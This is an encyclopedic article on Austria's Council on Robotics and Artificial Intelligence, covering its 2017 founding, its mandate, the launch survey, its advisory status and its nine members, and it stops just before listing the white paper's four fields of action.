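# The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence: founding, mandate and members

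## How and why was the council set up in 2017?

The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI) was a body of experts that advised the Austrian government on robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology set it up in 2017 under its Social Democratic minister, Jörg Leichtfried. Its chair was Sabine Köszegi, professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. The ministry presented the council to the public in August 2017, and the members held their first formal meeting on 24 October.

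The ministry (BMVIT) ran Austria's transport policy and shared research policy with the science ministry. In their foreword to BMWFW and BMVIT's *Austrian Research and Technology Report 2017* (2017), Leichtfried and the science minister, Reinhold Mitterlehner, ranked Austria second in the EU, behind Sweden, for research spending as a share of national output. The ministry was already working on autonomous machines. It published its *Action Plan Automated Driving 2016–2018* (2016) in June 2016, and in April 2017 it was promoting driverless public transport (bmvit Infothek, 2017). The same department was the climate ministry between 2020 and 2025, with innovation and technology still in its title, and is now the Federal Ministry for Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure (BMIMI).

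The European Forum Alpbach, where the presentation took place, is a conference that brings politicians, researchers and business people to a Tyrolean mountain village every August. Ministers often use it to announce plans. Its Technology Symposium ran from 24 to 26 August in 2017. The symposium's yearbook, *Technologie im Gespräch 2017* (2017), was about digitisation, and its editors argued that fear would be the wrong response to it.

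### From the hearings to the first meeting

Köszegi gave the fullest account of the founding four years later, in a broadcast discussion of Austria's AI policy on 18 October 2021, transcribed in the Austrian Parliament's *Zurück aus der Zukunft?* (2021). She said it became obvious under Leichtfried that Austria needed a strategy, and that the government needed experts from several disciplines to help develop it. The ministry then set up the council after some hearings, for which her recollection is the only evidence. She did not say who spoke at the hearings, when they took place or whether the ministry considered any other arrangement.

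The purpose she described is better supported. The council's first publication, the November 2018 white paper *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* ("Shaping Austria's future with robotics and artificial intelligence positively"), describes the council as an advisory body created to help develop and carry out a strategy of this kind. Köszegi chaired the group that wrote it, so it is not independent evidence, but it dates from three years before the broadcast. In *AIM AT 2030*, Michael Wiesmüller (2019), an official in the ministry's innovation section, also described the government's work on a national AI strategy as following on from the founding of the council.

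Another early member, the media psychologist Martina Mara, said in *Die Roboter kommen!*, an autumn 2017 article in the regional business magazine Die Macher, that it was high time for Austria to think about how it wanted to deal with the new technologies. She said that more and more countries were developing strategies, and that since the start of the year there had been moves in Brussels towards an EU-wide law on robots. (In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to propose rules on who is liable for damage that robots cause.) Mara also thought that earlier debates had often given too little weight to social and ethical questions, and she saw promise in the council because it brought together engineers, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers with representatives of industry and employees.

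Jobs were a large part of the Austrian debate that spring. In April, the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences had published a short dossier on robots and employment. ITA (2017) credited automation with securing jobs by keeping Austrian industry competitive, but also pointed to evidence that machine learning was extending automation to sectors it had barely touched before, such as road transport.

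The first day of the Technology Symposium, 24 August, included a plenary discussion in German on the same theme. The European Forum Alpbach's programme entry, *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!*, lists the speakers as Leichtfried, Köszegi, Mara and Oliver Nachtwey, a sociologist at the University of Basel. Rosa Lyon of the public broadcaster ORF chaired the discussion. The organisers announced a debate about deserted supermarkets, nursing robots in retirement homes and self-driving buses. They asked who decides where robots replace people, and whether Austria's economy would suffer if the country resisted.

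Leichtfried probably presented the council that day, though no source says so directly. The council's white paper places the presentation at the 2017 forum without naming a day. On 24 August, an institute at TU Wien announced that its head, the automation engineer Andreas Kugi, was a member of the ministry's new "Rat für Robotik". The minister, the chair and another member were on stage together that day, which made the panel the natural occasion to present the council. The European Forum Alpbach also lists Leichtfried in a second session on machines as colleagues, alongside Christoph Klein, director of the Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees.

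At this point the ministry had chosen eight people and reserved a ninth seat for the Federation of Austrian Industries, which had not yet named its expert. Die Macher reported that the council would start work in the autumn with a budget of one million euros, and that Mara's appointment was unpaid and ran for four years.

Austria held an early election between the council's presentation and its first meeting. The coalition of Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party had broken down in May 2017, and the parties had agreed to hold the election on 15 October. Leichtfried, a Social Democrat, presented the council during the campaign, seven weeks before the vote. His party lost first place to the People's Party, and he was an outgoing minister when the council constituted itself on 24 October. He left office on 18 December, when the People's Party and the right-wing Freedom Party formed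 a new government.

The council was to address its recommendations to the minister, but the minister who had picked its members would be out of office within eight weeks of their first meeting, long before they could have written anything substantial. Their advice would therefore go to a successor who had not asked for it. There may also have been an electoral motive, since a new council on robots and jobs gave a Social Democratic minister something to show in August, though no document proves or excludes this. But the council was not merely a campaign item, because Leichtfried's successor, Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party, kept it. When the white paper came out in November 2018, Hofer told the Austrian Parliament that the council was important because many ethical and social questions needed answers.

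### The survey on robots

For the launch, the ministry (BMVIT) issued a fact sheet, *Akzeptanz von Robotern* ("Acceptance of robots"). It opens with charts from an opinion survey, followed by short biographies of the council's members. For the survey, SORA, a Viennese polling institute, interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 people aged 16 and over, half by telephone and half online.

The survey question closest to the council's purpose was whether Austria needs a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots. 26% of respondents agreed strongly, 41% fairly, 18% a little and 7% not at all, while 8% did not know. Support was just as broad for a law on which jobs robots may take over from people, with 34% agreeing strongly and 33% fairly.

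Respondents felt more positive about robots at home than at work. For everyday life at home, 17% were enthusiastic and 44% confident, while 22% were worried and 8% angry. For the workplace, SORA counted only the 547 respondents who had jobs. Of these, 4% were enthusiastic and 32% confident, while 39% were worried and 15% angry. Part of the gap could come from the difference in who was counted, but it is too wide for that to be the likely explanation.

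Yet the unease was evidently about work in general, or other people's work, and few of those who were worried seem to have feared for their own. Only 27% of employed respondents strongly or fairly agreed that a robot could do large parts of their job on its own, and 38% did not agree at all. In the full sample, 72% thought people underestimate how much work robots already do, and 61% wanted less dependence on machines and screens.

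Asked about health care, 69% of respondents said they would certainly or probably let a robot support them while walking, and 66% would let one take their blood pressure. Only 22% would let a robot give them an injection, and the same share would let one operate on them. 51% expected self-driving cars to be commonplace on Austrian roads within a few years, and 49% expected robots to become as ordinary as smartphones. Only 16% thought that robots would have feelings and human qualities in twenty years.

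With a simple random sample of 1,000, a result of 67% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the clear majority for a strategy. The margin for the 547 working respondents is about four points. Other weaknesses matter more in judging how far these numbers support the founding of a council. SORA asked people whether they agreed with a statement about the strategy, and respondents tend to agree with such statements, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. The charts include no question about the cost or content of such a strategy.

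The published survey figures do not include a question about a council. People who want a strategy may be content for civil servants, a parliamentary committee or existing advisory bodies to write it. A public poll also cannot show whether a ministry lacks expertise. The survey did find that many Austrians were uneasy about robots at work and wanted rules, which is a reason to include employees' representatives and social scientists in whatever body advises the minister. The ministry published the figures together with the names of the people it had already chosen, so it is impossible to tell whether the survey influenced the decision or only helped to present it.

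### Was Austria a forerunner?

In the 2021 broadcast, the moderator dated the council to 2009 and asked Köszegi whether Austria had been a front-runner. She corrected the year to 2017 and agreed that Austria had been ahead in Europe at the time. As evidence, according to the Austrian Parliament's transcript, she recalled a call from Swiss radio: "Austria is founding a robot council! What do you do there?" The anecdote shows that the idea struck a foreign journalist as new, but it doesn't rule out similar bodies in other countries.

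Germany had taken up both halves of the subject earlier, in other forms. A committee of the German parliament held an expert session on robotics, work and society on 22 June 2016. *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Elkmann, 2016) contains a Fraunhofer research institute's written answers for that hearing, which did not lead to a standing body. The German transport ministry also had an ethics commission on automated driving, and a later paper on robot cars for the Austrian Parliament cites its June 2017 report. The commission is a closer parallel because there too a transport ministry called in outside experts, but it dealt only with vehicles and finished its work with the report.

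Finland is the strongest counterexample. Its economics minister appointed a steering group to prepare a national AI programme in May 2017, three months before the presentation at Alpbach. The group published its first report that October, when the Austrian council first met. In Britain, the House of Lords set up a select committee on AI in June 2017, although its members were legislators. Later, in September 2017, the French government asked the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani to prepare an AI strategy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which Köszegi joined, dates from 2018.

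Austria was early, but it was not the first European country whose government called in experts on AI. Köszegi's claim holds if "forerunner" means one of a small leading group. A stronger claim is possible for the council's design. It had robots in its name, members appointed for years rather than for one report, and seats for both employees and industry, and none of the other bodies named here combined all of these by August 2017. Austria's lead was in institutions rather than policy, and it did not last. In the same broadcast, Köszegi said that Austria's AI strategy, which the government presented only in August 2021, had come so late that the country was last in Europe.

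### The council's names

The council's official name is *Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz* (*Rat* means council). The abbreviation ACRAI comes from the English version, but Wiesmüller also used it in his German text. In the summer of 2017, shorter names were more common. BMVIT's fact sheet lists the members under the heading "Roboter-Rat", or robot council, and Die Macher adopted the same term. Köszegi's Swiss caller made it one word, "Roboterrat". The European Forum Alpbach used "Austrian Robotics Council" in English, and the file name of the white paper on the ministry's website includes "Robotikrat".

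Artificial intelligence was part of the council's task from the beginning, since Die Macher reported in 2017 that the experts were to work out strategies for both robotics and AI. However, the short names all leave out AI, and every survey question was about robots, machines or self-driving cars.

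## What was the council asked to do, and what authority did it have?

The mandate, printed at the front of the council's white paper, is less than a page long and has three numbered parts. The printed text has no date or signature and cites no law.

The council's basic task was to identify and discuss the current and future opportunities, risks and challenges arising from the use of robots, autonomous systems and AI. It was to do this at the technological, economic, social and legal levels. Ethics is not on that list, although the council later based its work on a set of ethical principles.

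The council was to use these discussions to build a strategic framework for the ministry's own activities in the field and to formulate guiding principles. The principles were to include opinions and recommendations on economic conditions, legal conditions, the prevention of harm, and public information. The list begins with "unter anderem" ("among other things"), so the council could add to it.

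Finally, the council was to turn the principles into recommendations and proposals for implementation, and to submit these regularly to the minister. The mandate sets no interval for these submissions.

### The four heads

The economic part of the mandate concerned conditions that promote innovation, so that Austria could make full use of the new technologies and keep its industry competitive. One question was how research funding could reach an economy made up largely of small and medium-sized firms, which the council saw as a particular feature of Austria.

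On legal matters, the council was to advise on rules that comply with EU law and make the use of robots and AI safe for people and society. For example, manufacturers design lightweight industrial robots to work in direct contact with people, unlike earlier rigid, specialised machines, so legislators have to consider whether existing safety standards are enough.

The third heading called for measures to recognise possible dangers and disadvantages in time, and to cushion or prevent them. *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), a paper for the cabinet by BMVIT and the digital ministry (BMDW), lists several such dangers, including the loss of whole occupations, discrimination caused by faulty data, synthetic images and voices that sway public opinion, and hacking with the help of AI. One question for the council would be how the government could notice, in time to retrain people,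 that software is taking over an occupation.

Under public information, the council was to plan activities that inform people about robots and AI and respond responsibly to their fears. It was cautious about telling the public when machines will match human intelligence. It cited analyses of AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, in which experts did not converge on a date and showed no sign of being more accurate than laypeople. Predictions also tended to place the breakthrough 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The council took this as a warning against rash forecasts, which could cause needless fear and unjustified scepticism.

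The last two parts of the council's mandate can conflict. The council was to look for dangers and also to help the ministry deal with public anxiety about them, but an adviser who finds a serious danger may have to make people more worried. In the white paper, the council wanted citizens to take part in the strategy process. One stated reason was to increase acceptance of the technology, which presumes that the technology deserves to be accepted.

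The mandate does not mention work or employees, which is surprising given the support in BMVIT's launch survey for a law on robots and jobs. The council could treat job losses as a harm to society, but it went further and made work and qualifications one of the four fields of action in its white paper.

### Why "autonomous cognitive systems"?

The mandate treats robots and autonomous systems as one subject and AI as another. In its white paper, the council grouped both under the term "autonomous cognitive systems".

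The council started from robots, which it defined as machines that carry out tasks partly or fully autonomously. Software had given these machines more and more cognitive abilities. They could process sensor data, build a model of their surroundings, make plans to reach a goal, decide and act on those plans, and improve through machine learning. The council's examples were collaborative robots in factories, self-driving cars, powered exoskeletons, social and medical robots, and software agents, which have no body.

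AI is an essential part of all these systems, and the council thought it hardly possible to separate the terms. It cited the European Commission's 2018 definition of AI as systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve particular goals. The definition covers both pure software, such as a search engine or voice assistant, and AI built into a device, such as a drone. A robot with such software therefore falls under both terms.

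The council also said that technology was changing quickly and that a broad term would let it consider new developments without first arguing about whether they were robots. It could still discuss robots or AI separately when a case required it.

The broad term made clear, as the nickname "robot council" had not, that the council's work covered programs that sort job applications as well as machines on a factory floor. The term is less useful for older automation. A welding robot that repeats one fixed movement does a job that a person used to do, but it has few of the cognitive abilities on the council's list. Even the white paper's title, summary and most of its recommendations refer to "robotics and AI" instead.

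### What "advisory" meant

The council called itself a *Beratungsorgan*, an advisory body. Its recommendations were available to everyone in politics, society, business and research. It also aimed to give opinions and recommendations "proactively" where necessary, without waiting to be asked.

The mandate gave the council no power to decide anything or bind anyone. The council could not make rules, award research money or inspect companies. The minister did not have to follow its recommendations, reply to them or explain why he had rejected them, and the ministry did not have to consult the council before drafting a regulation. Publishing its advice was probably the council's strongest means of influence, because journalists and members of parliament could then read the advice and ask a minister about it.

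In the cabinet paper of 23 November 2018, BMVIT and BMDW proposed a national AI strategy and wanted the government to draw it up "in close coordination" with the council. They named the white paper, international studies and a communication from the European Commission as bases for the strategy. But a ministry was to lead each of the seven working groups, BMVIT was to coordinate the whole process, and the groups were to report their progress to the cabinet. The paper gave the council neither a working group of its own nor the right to approve the strategy.

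Leonore Gewessler, who later headed the renamed ministry, described the council's role similarly in an answer to parliament. Gewessler (2021) reported that about 170 experts had taken part in 14 workshops on the strategy, and that there had also been "several" coordination talks with the council. The council was therefore a regular participant in the discussion, but one of many.

Two of the strategy's aims in the cabinet paper repeat the parts of the mandate on law and harm almost word for word, except that they leave out robots. This does not show that the council influenced the strategy, because the matching sentences come from the council's instructions and not from its advice. The most likely explanation is that officials in the same ministry wrote both texts, or copied one into the other.

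### Legal basis and resources

The council's authority very probably came from a ministerial decision alone. According to the council, the ministry set it up, and the OECD's *AI in Austria*, an overview of national AI policies, credits the minister with doing so. Neither source mentions an act of parliament or a regulation. A body established by either would normally cite it when publishing its mandate.

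In June 2018 the member of parliament Stephanie Cox (2018), in *AI Strategie und neue Datenpolitik für Österreich*, asked the transport minister whether he planned an independent, interdisciplinary ethics committee for AI and, if so, what its tasks, powers, funding and legal basis would be. She did not mention the council, which the same ministry had been running for eight months. She may not have regarded it as an ethics committee, or she may not have heard of it.

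The only figure for the council's funding is the one million euros that Die Macher reported, which would come to 250,000 euros a year over the four years of Martina Mara's appointment. For comparison, the Federal Council member Marlies Doppler (2024), in *KI-Beirat*, put the cost of a later government AI service desk, including its expert advisory board, at 700,000 euros a year. The comparison is rough because that sum had to pay for a public service as well as for advice.

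Neither the mandate nor the ministry's launch fact sheet mentions a budget, a secretariat or a term of office. The other members may have had four-year terms like Mara's, but hers is the only one on record. Ministry staff may have organised the meetings, as is common with such bodies, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Austria's research council had a much firmer legal basis than the robotics council. The Council for Research and Technology Development, or "Austrian Council" in English, advised the government on research policy under an act of parliament. According to its *Council members* page, which sets out the rules from its last years, it had eight voting members. The science minister appointed four of them, and the minister for climate and innovation, whose department had once been BMVIT, appointed the other four. Members served for five years and could serve one further term.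 Four ministers, including the finance minister, also sat on the council without a vote, in person or through a representative.

The act did not give the research council power over policy. Hofer (2018) told the Federal Council, the upper house of parliament, that the research council wrote reports, commissioned studies and made recommendations. The Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence had no power over policy either, and a minister could ignore either council.

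The research council was more secure than the robotics council and had more direct access to ministers. Its members had a fixed term set by law, and the finance minister, who would have to fund many of its proposals, had a seat on it. None of the robotics council's nine members was a minister or ministry official, so it had to pass on its advice by letter, publication or personal contact.

The research council was set up by statute, but its mandate still ended on 30 June 2023. A new act replaced it with a successor, which FORWIT's *Federal government appoints new research council as central advisory body* describes as an independent legal organisation under public law. The robotics council had no comparable protection. If it rested on a ministerial decision alone, a minister could have changed its task or stopped convening it without asking parliament.

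### Whom did the council advise?

The founding texts differ on the council's task and authority. Under the mandate, the council was to provide a framework for "the ministry's own" activities and make its recommendations to the transport minister. In the introduction to the white paper, the council addressed all the ministries concerned and wrote that its recommendations "necessarily" went beyond BMVIT's narrower technology policy. When the government launched the AI strategy a few days later, a national newspaper called the council an advisory body of the federal government.

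The council had a good practical reason for the wider reading. A transport minister could fund research on robots and regulate tests of self-driving cars, but could not reform labour law or the school curriculum. The seven working groups in the cabinet paper show how widely the subject was spread:

| Lead ministry | Working groups |
|---|---|
| Transport, innovation and technology (BMVIT) | Research and innovation; infrastructure |
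| Digital and economic affairs (BMDW) | AI in the public sector; industry and business; governance, security and law |
| Labour, social affairs and health | Society, ethics and the labour market |
| Education and science | Qualifications and training |

Two of the mandate's topics, legal conditions and the prevention of harm, were thus mostly the responsibility of ministries other than the one that had set up the council. If the council had kept strictly to the mandate's wording, it would have sent much of its advice to a minister who could not act on it.

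Other ministries did not have to follow the council's advice, and there is little sign that the digital ministry did at first. Cox had sent it the same questions about an AI strategy and an ethics committee. The digital minister, Margarete Schramböck (2018), replied in August 2018 that the government was still setting up the bodies it needed for a coordinated AI strategy. She did not mention the council in her answer to those questions, although it had existed for ten months. She was answering for her own department and may have known about the council, but the omission suggests that she did not yet treat it as an adviser to the whole government.

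Three months later Schramböck and Hofer jointly signed the cabinet paper, and the council became part of a process involving several ministries. A later cabinet paper from the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) lists the founding of the council in 2017 among the steps that led to the finished AI strategy. By the end of 2018, the newspaper's description was close to the council's actual role but wrong about its formal position. The council was still one ministry's advisory body, and other ministers consulted it by choice.

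The science minister, Martin Polaschek (2023), told parliament that Austria needed an advisory body on research and innovation "for the whole federal government". He gave this as his reason for dissolving the existing councils and creating a new one.

### The intended partners

Other bodies worked on subjects that overlapped with the robotics council's. In the white paper, the council named three with which it sought to cooperate: the Bioethics Commission, the council on autonomous driving and the advisory board of the digitalisation agency.

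The Bioethics Commission advises the Federal Chancellor on ethical questions in medicine and biology, and would have had an interest in care robots and in software that diagnoses diseases. The council on autonomous driving overlapped more directly with the robotics council, because the robotics council included self-driving cars among its examples of autonomous cognitive systems. The digitalisation agency's advisory board dealt with the wider digital change in which firms were beginning to use AI.

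The council gave these three as examples and also wanted to work with other Austrian, European and international bodies. In particular, it saw itself as responsible for exchanging information with the EU expert group and helping the Austrian government play an active part in European policy on robots and AI. Cooperation was voluntary on all sides. The mandate does not specify which body should lead on a shared subject, or what should happen if the robotics council and the council on autonomous driving gave a minister conflicting advice about self-driving cars.

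## Who sat on the council, and whom did they represent?

The council had nine members when it adopted its white paper in 2018. Seven were academics, who sat as experts in their fields and not on behalf of any organisation. The other two were Sylvia Kuba of the Chamber of Labour and Franz Höller, an automation company executive who almost certainly represented the Federation of Austrian Industries.

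### The chair

Köszegi studied business administration, not engineering or computer science, in Vienna and Illinois. She took her doctorate at the University of Vienna and became a professor at TU Wien in 2009. According to her TU Wien staff profile, *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, she works on the links between technology, work and organisation, including software that helps people negotiate and settle conflicts, and the effects of robots and AI on workplaces. She has also published on gender, and won an Austrian state prize for that work in 2020.

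Much of this research concerns trust. Köszegi wrote her dissertation on trust in "virtual organisations", and by November 2018 she headed a doctoral programme at TU Wien called "Trust in Robots". BMVIT announced in its launch fact sheet that she would spend the coming academic year as a visiting professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, working on a project about social robots, which are built to interact with people. She was new to advising governments, which TU Wien says she began doing in 2017.

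The ministry, not the members, evidently chose the chair. Its fact sheet lists Köszegi as chair in August 2017, two months before the first formal meeting. *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, a short biography from GENDERACTION, a European project on gender equality in research, also lists her as chair from August.

The choice of Köszegi as chair suggests that the ministry was more concerned with how robots would affect work than with how to build them, though no document explains it. Andreas Kugi or Matthias Scheutz would have been a more obvious chair for a mainly technical council. The ministry's survey also included questions about robots at work, which supports this reading. However, Köszegi also directed an MBA programme in entrepreneurship and innovation, so the ministry may equally have wanted someone whom both employees and companies would accept.

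### The nine members

The posts below are those that the council gave in its white paper.

| Member | Post in November 2018 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Sabine Köszegi (chair) | Professor, TU Wien | Labour science and organisation |
| Matthias Scheutz (deputy chair) | Professor, Tufts University, Massachusetts | Cognitive and computer science |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Professor, University of Vienna | Philosophy of media and technology |
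| Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki | Head of department, FH Technikum Wien | Industrial engineering |
| Franz Höller | Chief technology officer, KEBA AG, Linz | Industrial automation |
| Sylvia Kuba | Head of digitalisation, Chamber of Labour, Vienna | Digital change and working conditions |
| Andreas Kugi | Professor, TU Wien | Automation and control engineering |
| Martina Mara | Professor, Johannes Kepler University Linz | Robot psychology |
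| Erich Schweighofer | Associate professor, University of Vienna | Legal informatics, international and EU law |

Kugi, Engelhardt-Nowitzki and Höller knew industrial production best. Kugi worked with more than 40 companies, had a share in 93 patents and ran a laboratory on process control in the steel industry. His interests extended beyond industry, since his institute, ACIN, was publicising care robots in March 2017. Engelhardt-Nowitzki had studied biology and business administration and spent ten years in industry before becoming a professor of industrial logistics. In 2017 she ran the degree programmes in mechatronics and robotics at FH Technikum Wien, a university of applied sciences.

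Scheutz was the only member whose post was in computer science. He had studied philosophy and computer engineering in Vienna before moving to the United States, where he directed a laboratory studying how people and robots interact. The council's umbrella term, "autonomous cognitive systems", resembles the vocabulary of his field, though the white paper does not credit any passage to a particular member.

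The remaining academics specialised in ethics, psychology and law. Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher, had run a Dutch centre for ethics and technology and was president of the international Society for Philosophy and Technology. Mara had written her doctorate on the psychology of humanlike robots and studied how to design robots that people do not find threatening. She had also been a journalist and wrote a newspaper column on technology, which was useful experience for a council that had to inform the public. Schweighofer was a lawyer and business informatics specialist who had worked for the European Commission for five years. His main field, legal informatics, covers the law on computing and the use of computers in legal work.

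The council said it chose this mixture because robots and AI raise questions too complex for one discipline. Its white paper listed its experts' fields as robotics and automation, AI, machine learning, computer science, law, the social and economic sciences, psychology and the philosophy of technology. Machine learning is the least well supported of these, because neither the ministry's biographies nor the posts listed in the white paper mention it for any member, although the council credited deep neural networks with "astonishing" successes. Scheutz was probably the best placed to cover it.

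The membership helps explain why the council went beyond its mandate on the subject of work. The chair was a professional researcher of work, and Kuba's job was to examine new forms of employment and how technology changes existing ones. The membership may also explain the council's approach to ethics, for which it adopted principles from "Ethically Aligned Design", an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. Coeckelbergh's list of his advisory posts, *policy advising*, records that he joined one of the initiative's committees in 2016. He may have proposed the principles, but they were well known in the field and other members could have done so.

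### From eight names to nine

All eight people on the ministry's list of August 2017 were still members in November 2018. Höller, the only addition, joined at some point in those fifteen months and may or may not have attended the first meeting in October 2017. The council wrote that the Federation of Austrian Industries had a representative among its members, but did not state that it was Höller. It must have been him, unless the Federation chose someone already on the council, because its seat was still empty when the ministry named the other eight.

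By the time of the white paper, Scheutz, an ordinary member on the ministry's list, had become deputy chair, and Mara had changed jobs. In August 2017 she led research on robot psychology at the Ars Electronica Futurelab, the research lab of a Linz art and technology organisation. According to her CV at the European Forum Alpbach, she had taught at universities since 2010 but became a professor only in 2018. Strictly speaking, then, the council began with six academics in university posts, not seven.

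There is no record of anyone joining or leaving after November 2018. Coeckelbergh lists his membership as 2017 to 2021, but the sources give different dates for when membership ended.

### Seats for employees and industry

The council said it included representatives of the Chamber of Labour and the Federation of Austrian Industries alongside its experts because it expected robots and AI to change the economy and working life profoundly. The Federation represented the companies that would decide whether to buy the machines, and the Chamber represented the employees who would have to work with them or might lose their jobs to them.

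The ministry had already worked with both organisations. Plattform Industrie 4.0 Österreich (2017), a fact sheet from an association that promotes digitally networked production, lists the ministry, the Federal Chamber of Labour and the Federation among the association's founding members. The others were a trade union for production workers and two trade associations, for the electrical and metal industries. The association's aims included good working conditions and high employment as well as innovation. The ministry probably drew on this partnership when it put together the robotics council, but with only one seat for each side.

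Most Austrian employees belong to the Chamber of Labour by law, whereas companies join the Federation by choice. *industrie aktuell* (2018), a periodical of the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO), put the Federation's membership at more than 4,400, drawn from manufacturing, banking and insurance, infrastructure and services related to industry. The Economic Chamber, to which almost all businesses must belong, including the smallest, is the legal counterpart of the Chamber of Labour, but it had no seat on the council.

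The council was supposed to consider how research funding could reach small and medium-sized firms, but Höller's company, KEBA, was not one of them. *Was bringen mir die neuen Technologien?*, an article on KEBA in the magazine Die Macher, put its workforce at almost 1,000, about four times the EU's upper limit for a medium-sized firm. Höller still knew some of the practical obstacles that smaller companies also face. He told the magazine that KEBA was working on data security and on connecting machines across companies, which was difficult because different manufacturers' systems did not yet "speak the same language".

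KEBA also had a commercial interest in the council's subject, because it sold automation technology as well as using it. That is normal for an industry representative, and the Federation's seat existed to bring in industry's view. Höller was also linked to research as deputy chairman of the partner companies' association at a software research centre, according to SCCH's *Ing. Franz Höller (Obmann Stv.)*.

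The two sides were formally equal, but industry had more support among the other members. Like Höller, Kugi and Engelhardt-Nowitzki understood how firms develop and use machines, Kugi through his many company partnerships and Engelhardt-Nowitzki through years in business. Köszegi was an expert on work, but only Kuba came from an organisation with a duty to defend employees' interests.

### How balanced was the selection?

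There is little evidence of how the ministry picked its experts. The council wrote only that it had brought in people from different disciplines. No call for applications, list of criteria or record of rejected candidates is known. The Federation appears to have named its own representative, since the ministry left the place open for it. The Chamber of Labour may have done the same with Kuba, one of its employees.

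Four of the nine members, including the chair, were women. The ministry's original list had four women and four men, and Höller joined later. In the technical subjects, Engelhardt-Nowitzki was the only woman, alongside three men, Scheutz, Kugi and Höller.

Six council members worked in Vienna, two in Linz and one in Massachusetts. TU Wien and the University of Vienna supplied two professors each, while the large universities in Graz and Innsbruck supplied none. Having most members in Vienna made meetings easier to arrange but left out much of the country's research and industry.

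The more serious gap was in representation for the people on whom others would use these systems. The council discussed medical robots, care for the elderly and software that makes decisions about individuals, yet the white paper lists no member representing a patients', consumers' or civil-rights organisation, and none of the nine held a post as a doctor or nurse. Kuba could partly make up for the missing consumer group, because the Chamber of Labour also advises consumers, but her own job was about digital change and work. Schweighofer knew data law, and Coeckelbergh and Mara had studied how robots affect people, so they could explain the risks patients faced but could not say what patients wanted.

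A council of nine cannot seat every group with an interest in AI, and a larger one might have found it harder to agree. Aware of this problem, the council wrote in the white paper that developers should involve the people concerned as fully as possible, so that technology would benefit the whole of society and not only particular interests. It also recommended that the government consult groups from health, housing and transport, along with ordinary citizens, when drawing up the national strategy. This was a reasonable way to include people who had no seat, but it depended on the government to carry it out.

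### Two members on the EU expert group

Köszegi and Coeckelbergh also belonged to the EU expert group on AI. Coeckelbergh says he was a member from 2018 to 2020. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and its recommendations on policy and investment that June. TU Wien says Köszegi contributed significantly to both.

The overlap gave the council a direct way to exchange information with Brussels. Two of its members were already taking part in the EU group's discussions when the council recommended close ties between that group and the Austrian strategy. The overlap also makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common. If both recommended transparent AI systems, for instance, that was partly because the same two people had advised both.

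Köszegi and Coeckelbergh also co-wrote *Envisioning our future with robots & AI* (2018), a 15-page chapter that the University of Vienna classifies as philosophy. It appeared in *Re:thinking Europe* (2018), an anthology from the Council for Research and Technology Development (RFTE), the statutory research council. The publisher's announcement, reproduced in Nini Tsiklauri's *Buchveröffentlichung „Re:thinking Europe“*, presents the book as a contribution to the debate on the EU's future, with ideas for combining innovation and digital change with social cohesion. Other contributors included the Austrian president, Alexander Van der Bellen, and the EU's research commissioner, Carlos Moedas.

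RFTE presented the anthology in Vienna on 12 September 2018, about two months before the white paper appeared. Two members wrote the chapter under their own names, not as a statement by the council.

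## How did the council work, and how long did it last?

The white paper is the best evidence of how the council worked, since no minutes or annual reports are known. The council described the paper, which is about 60 pages long, as its first written statement. The members adopted it roughly a year after their first meeting. They last consulted their online sources on 1 October 2018, so they had probably almost finished writing seven weeks before the presentation in November.

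### Working methods and ethical principles

The council worked across disciplines and on its own initiative, and it wanted its recommendations to be as concrete and as close to everyday life as possible. There is no record of a minister asking for its opinion on a particular question, or of the council working with the bodies it named as partners.

The members chose the white paper's priorities in what they called a detailed discussion, and they relied mostly on published research. They used two studies of Austrian robotics that the ministry had commissioned, job forecasts from the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and some of their own work, such as an essay by Matthias Scheutz on one-sided emotional bonds with social robots. As evidence of public reservations about robots, they cited a European survey from 2012 rather than the one the ministry had published when it launched the council.

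There is no public count of the council's meetings, and only the first has a known date. No rules of procedure or voting records have been found, and nothing shows whether the members formed working groups or held hearings. The hearings that Köszegi recalled took place before the ministry set up the council.

The chapters of the white paper are unsigned and include no dissenting opinion, although Sylvia Kuba and Franz Höller came from opposite sides of the labour market. Some passages on work look like a compromise between the two sides. For instance, the council repeated industry's complaint that a shortage of skilled workers was slowing growth, but also called for measures against insecure employment. It published the paper under its own name from an address in central Vienna that was not the ministry's, so it may have had an office outside the ministry. It is not known who worked there.

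The council followed a set of ethical principles in its own advice and recommended them to politicians in Austria and abroad. The first is respect for human rights, including dignity, privacy, and economic, cultural and social rights. The council also listed fairness and solidarity, with protection for weaker members of society, as well as democracy, non-discrimination, and personal and shared responsibility. It added "responsible innovation", which means that developers consider ethical and social effects while they can still change the design.

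The council's positions on particular problems are more informative than these principles, which few people would object to and which rarely settle a difficult case. It wanted AI systems to be transparent where this was technically possible and helped to protect people, and it mentioned two techniques that experts were discussing. An "ethical black box" would store a system's algorithms and decision rules so that others could later explain its decisions. A counterfactual explanation would show people what would have changed a decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned slightly more.

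The council held that machines cannot and should not bear moral responsibility, so people must bear it. But it did not want manufacturers to take this as permission to build autonomous machines without ethical safeguards, and it recommended building rules for ethical behaviour into their design. One of its examples was a self-driving car that could avoid a rear-end collision only by ignoring a stop sign.

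### What the white paper recommended

The council proposed three cornerstones for a national strategy. "Smart governance" meant broad participation in drafting the strategy. "Smart innovation" meant well-targeted spending on research and development, with attention to smaller firms. "Smart regulation" meant rules that protect safety and fundamental rights without hindering innovation.

It then chose four fields of action, which only partly match the four heads of its mandate:

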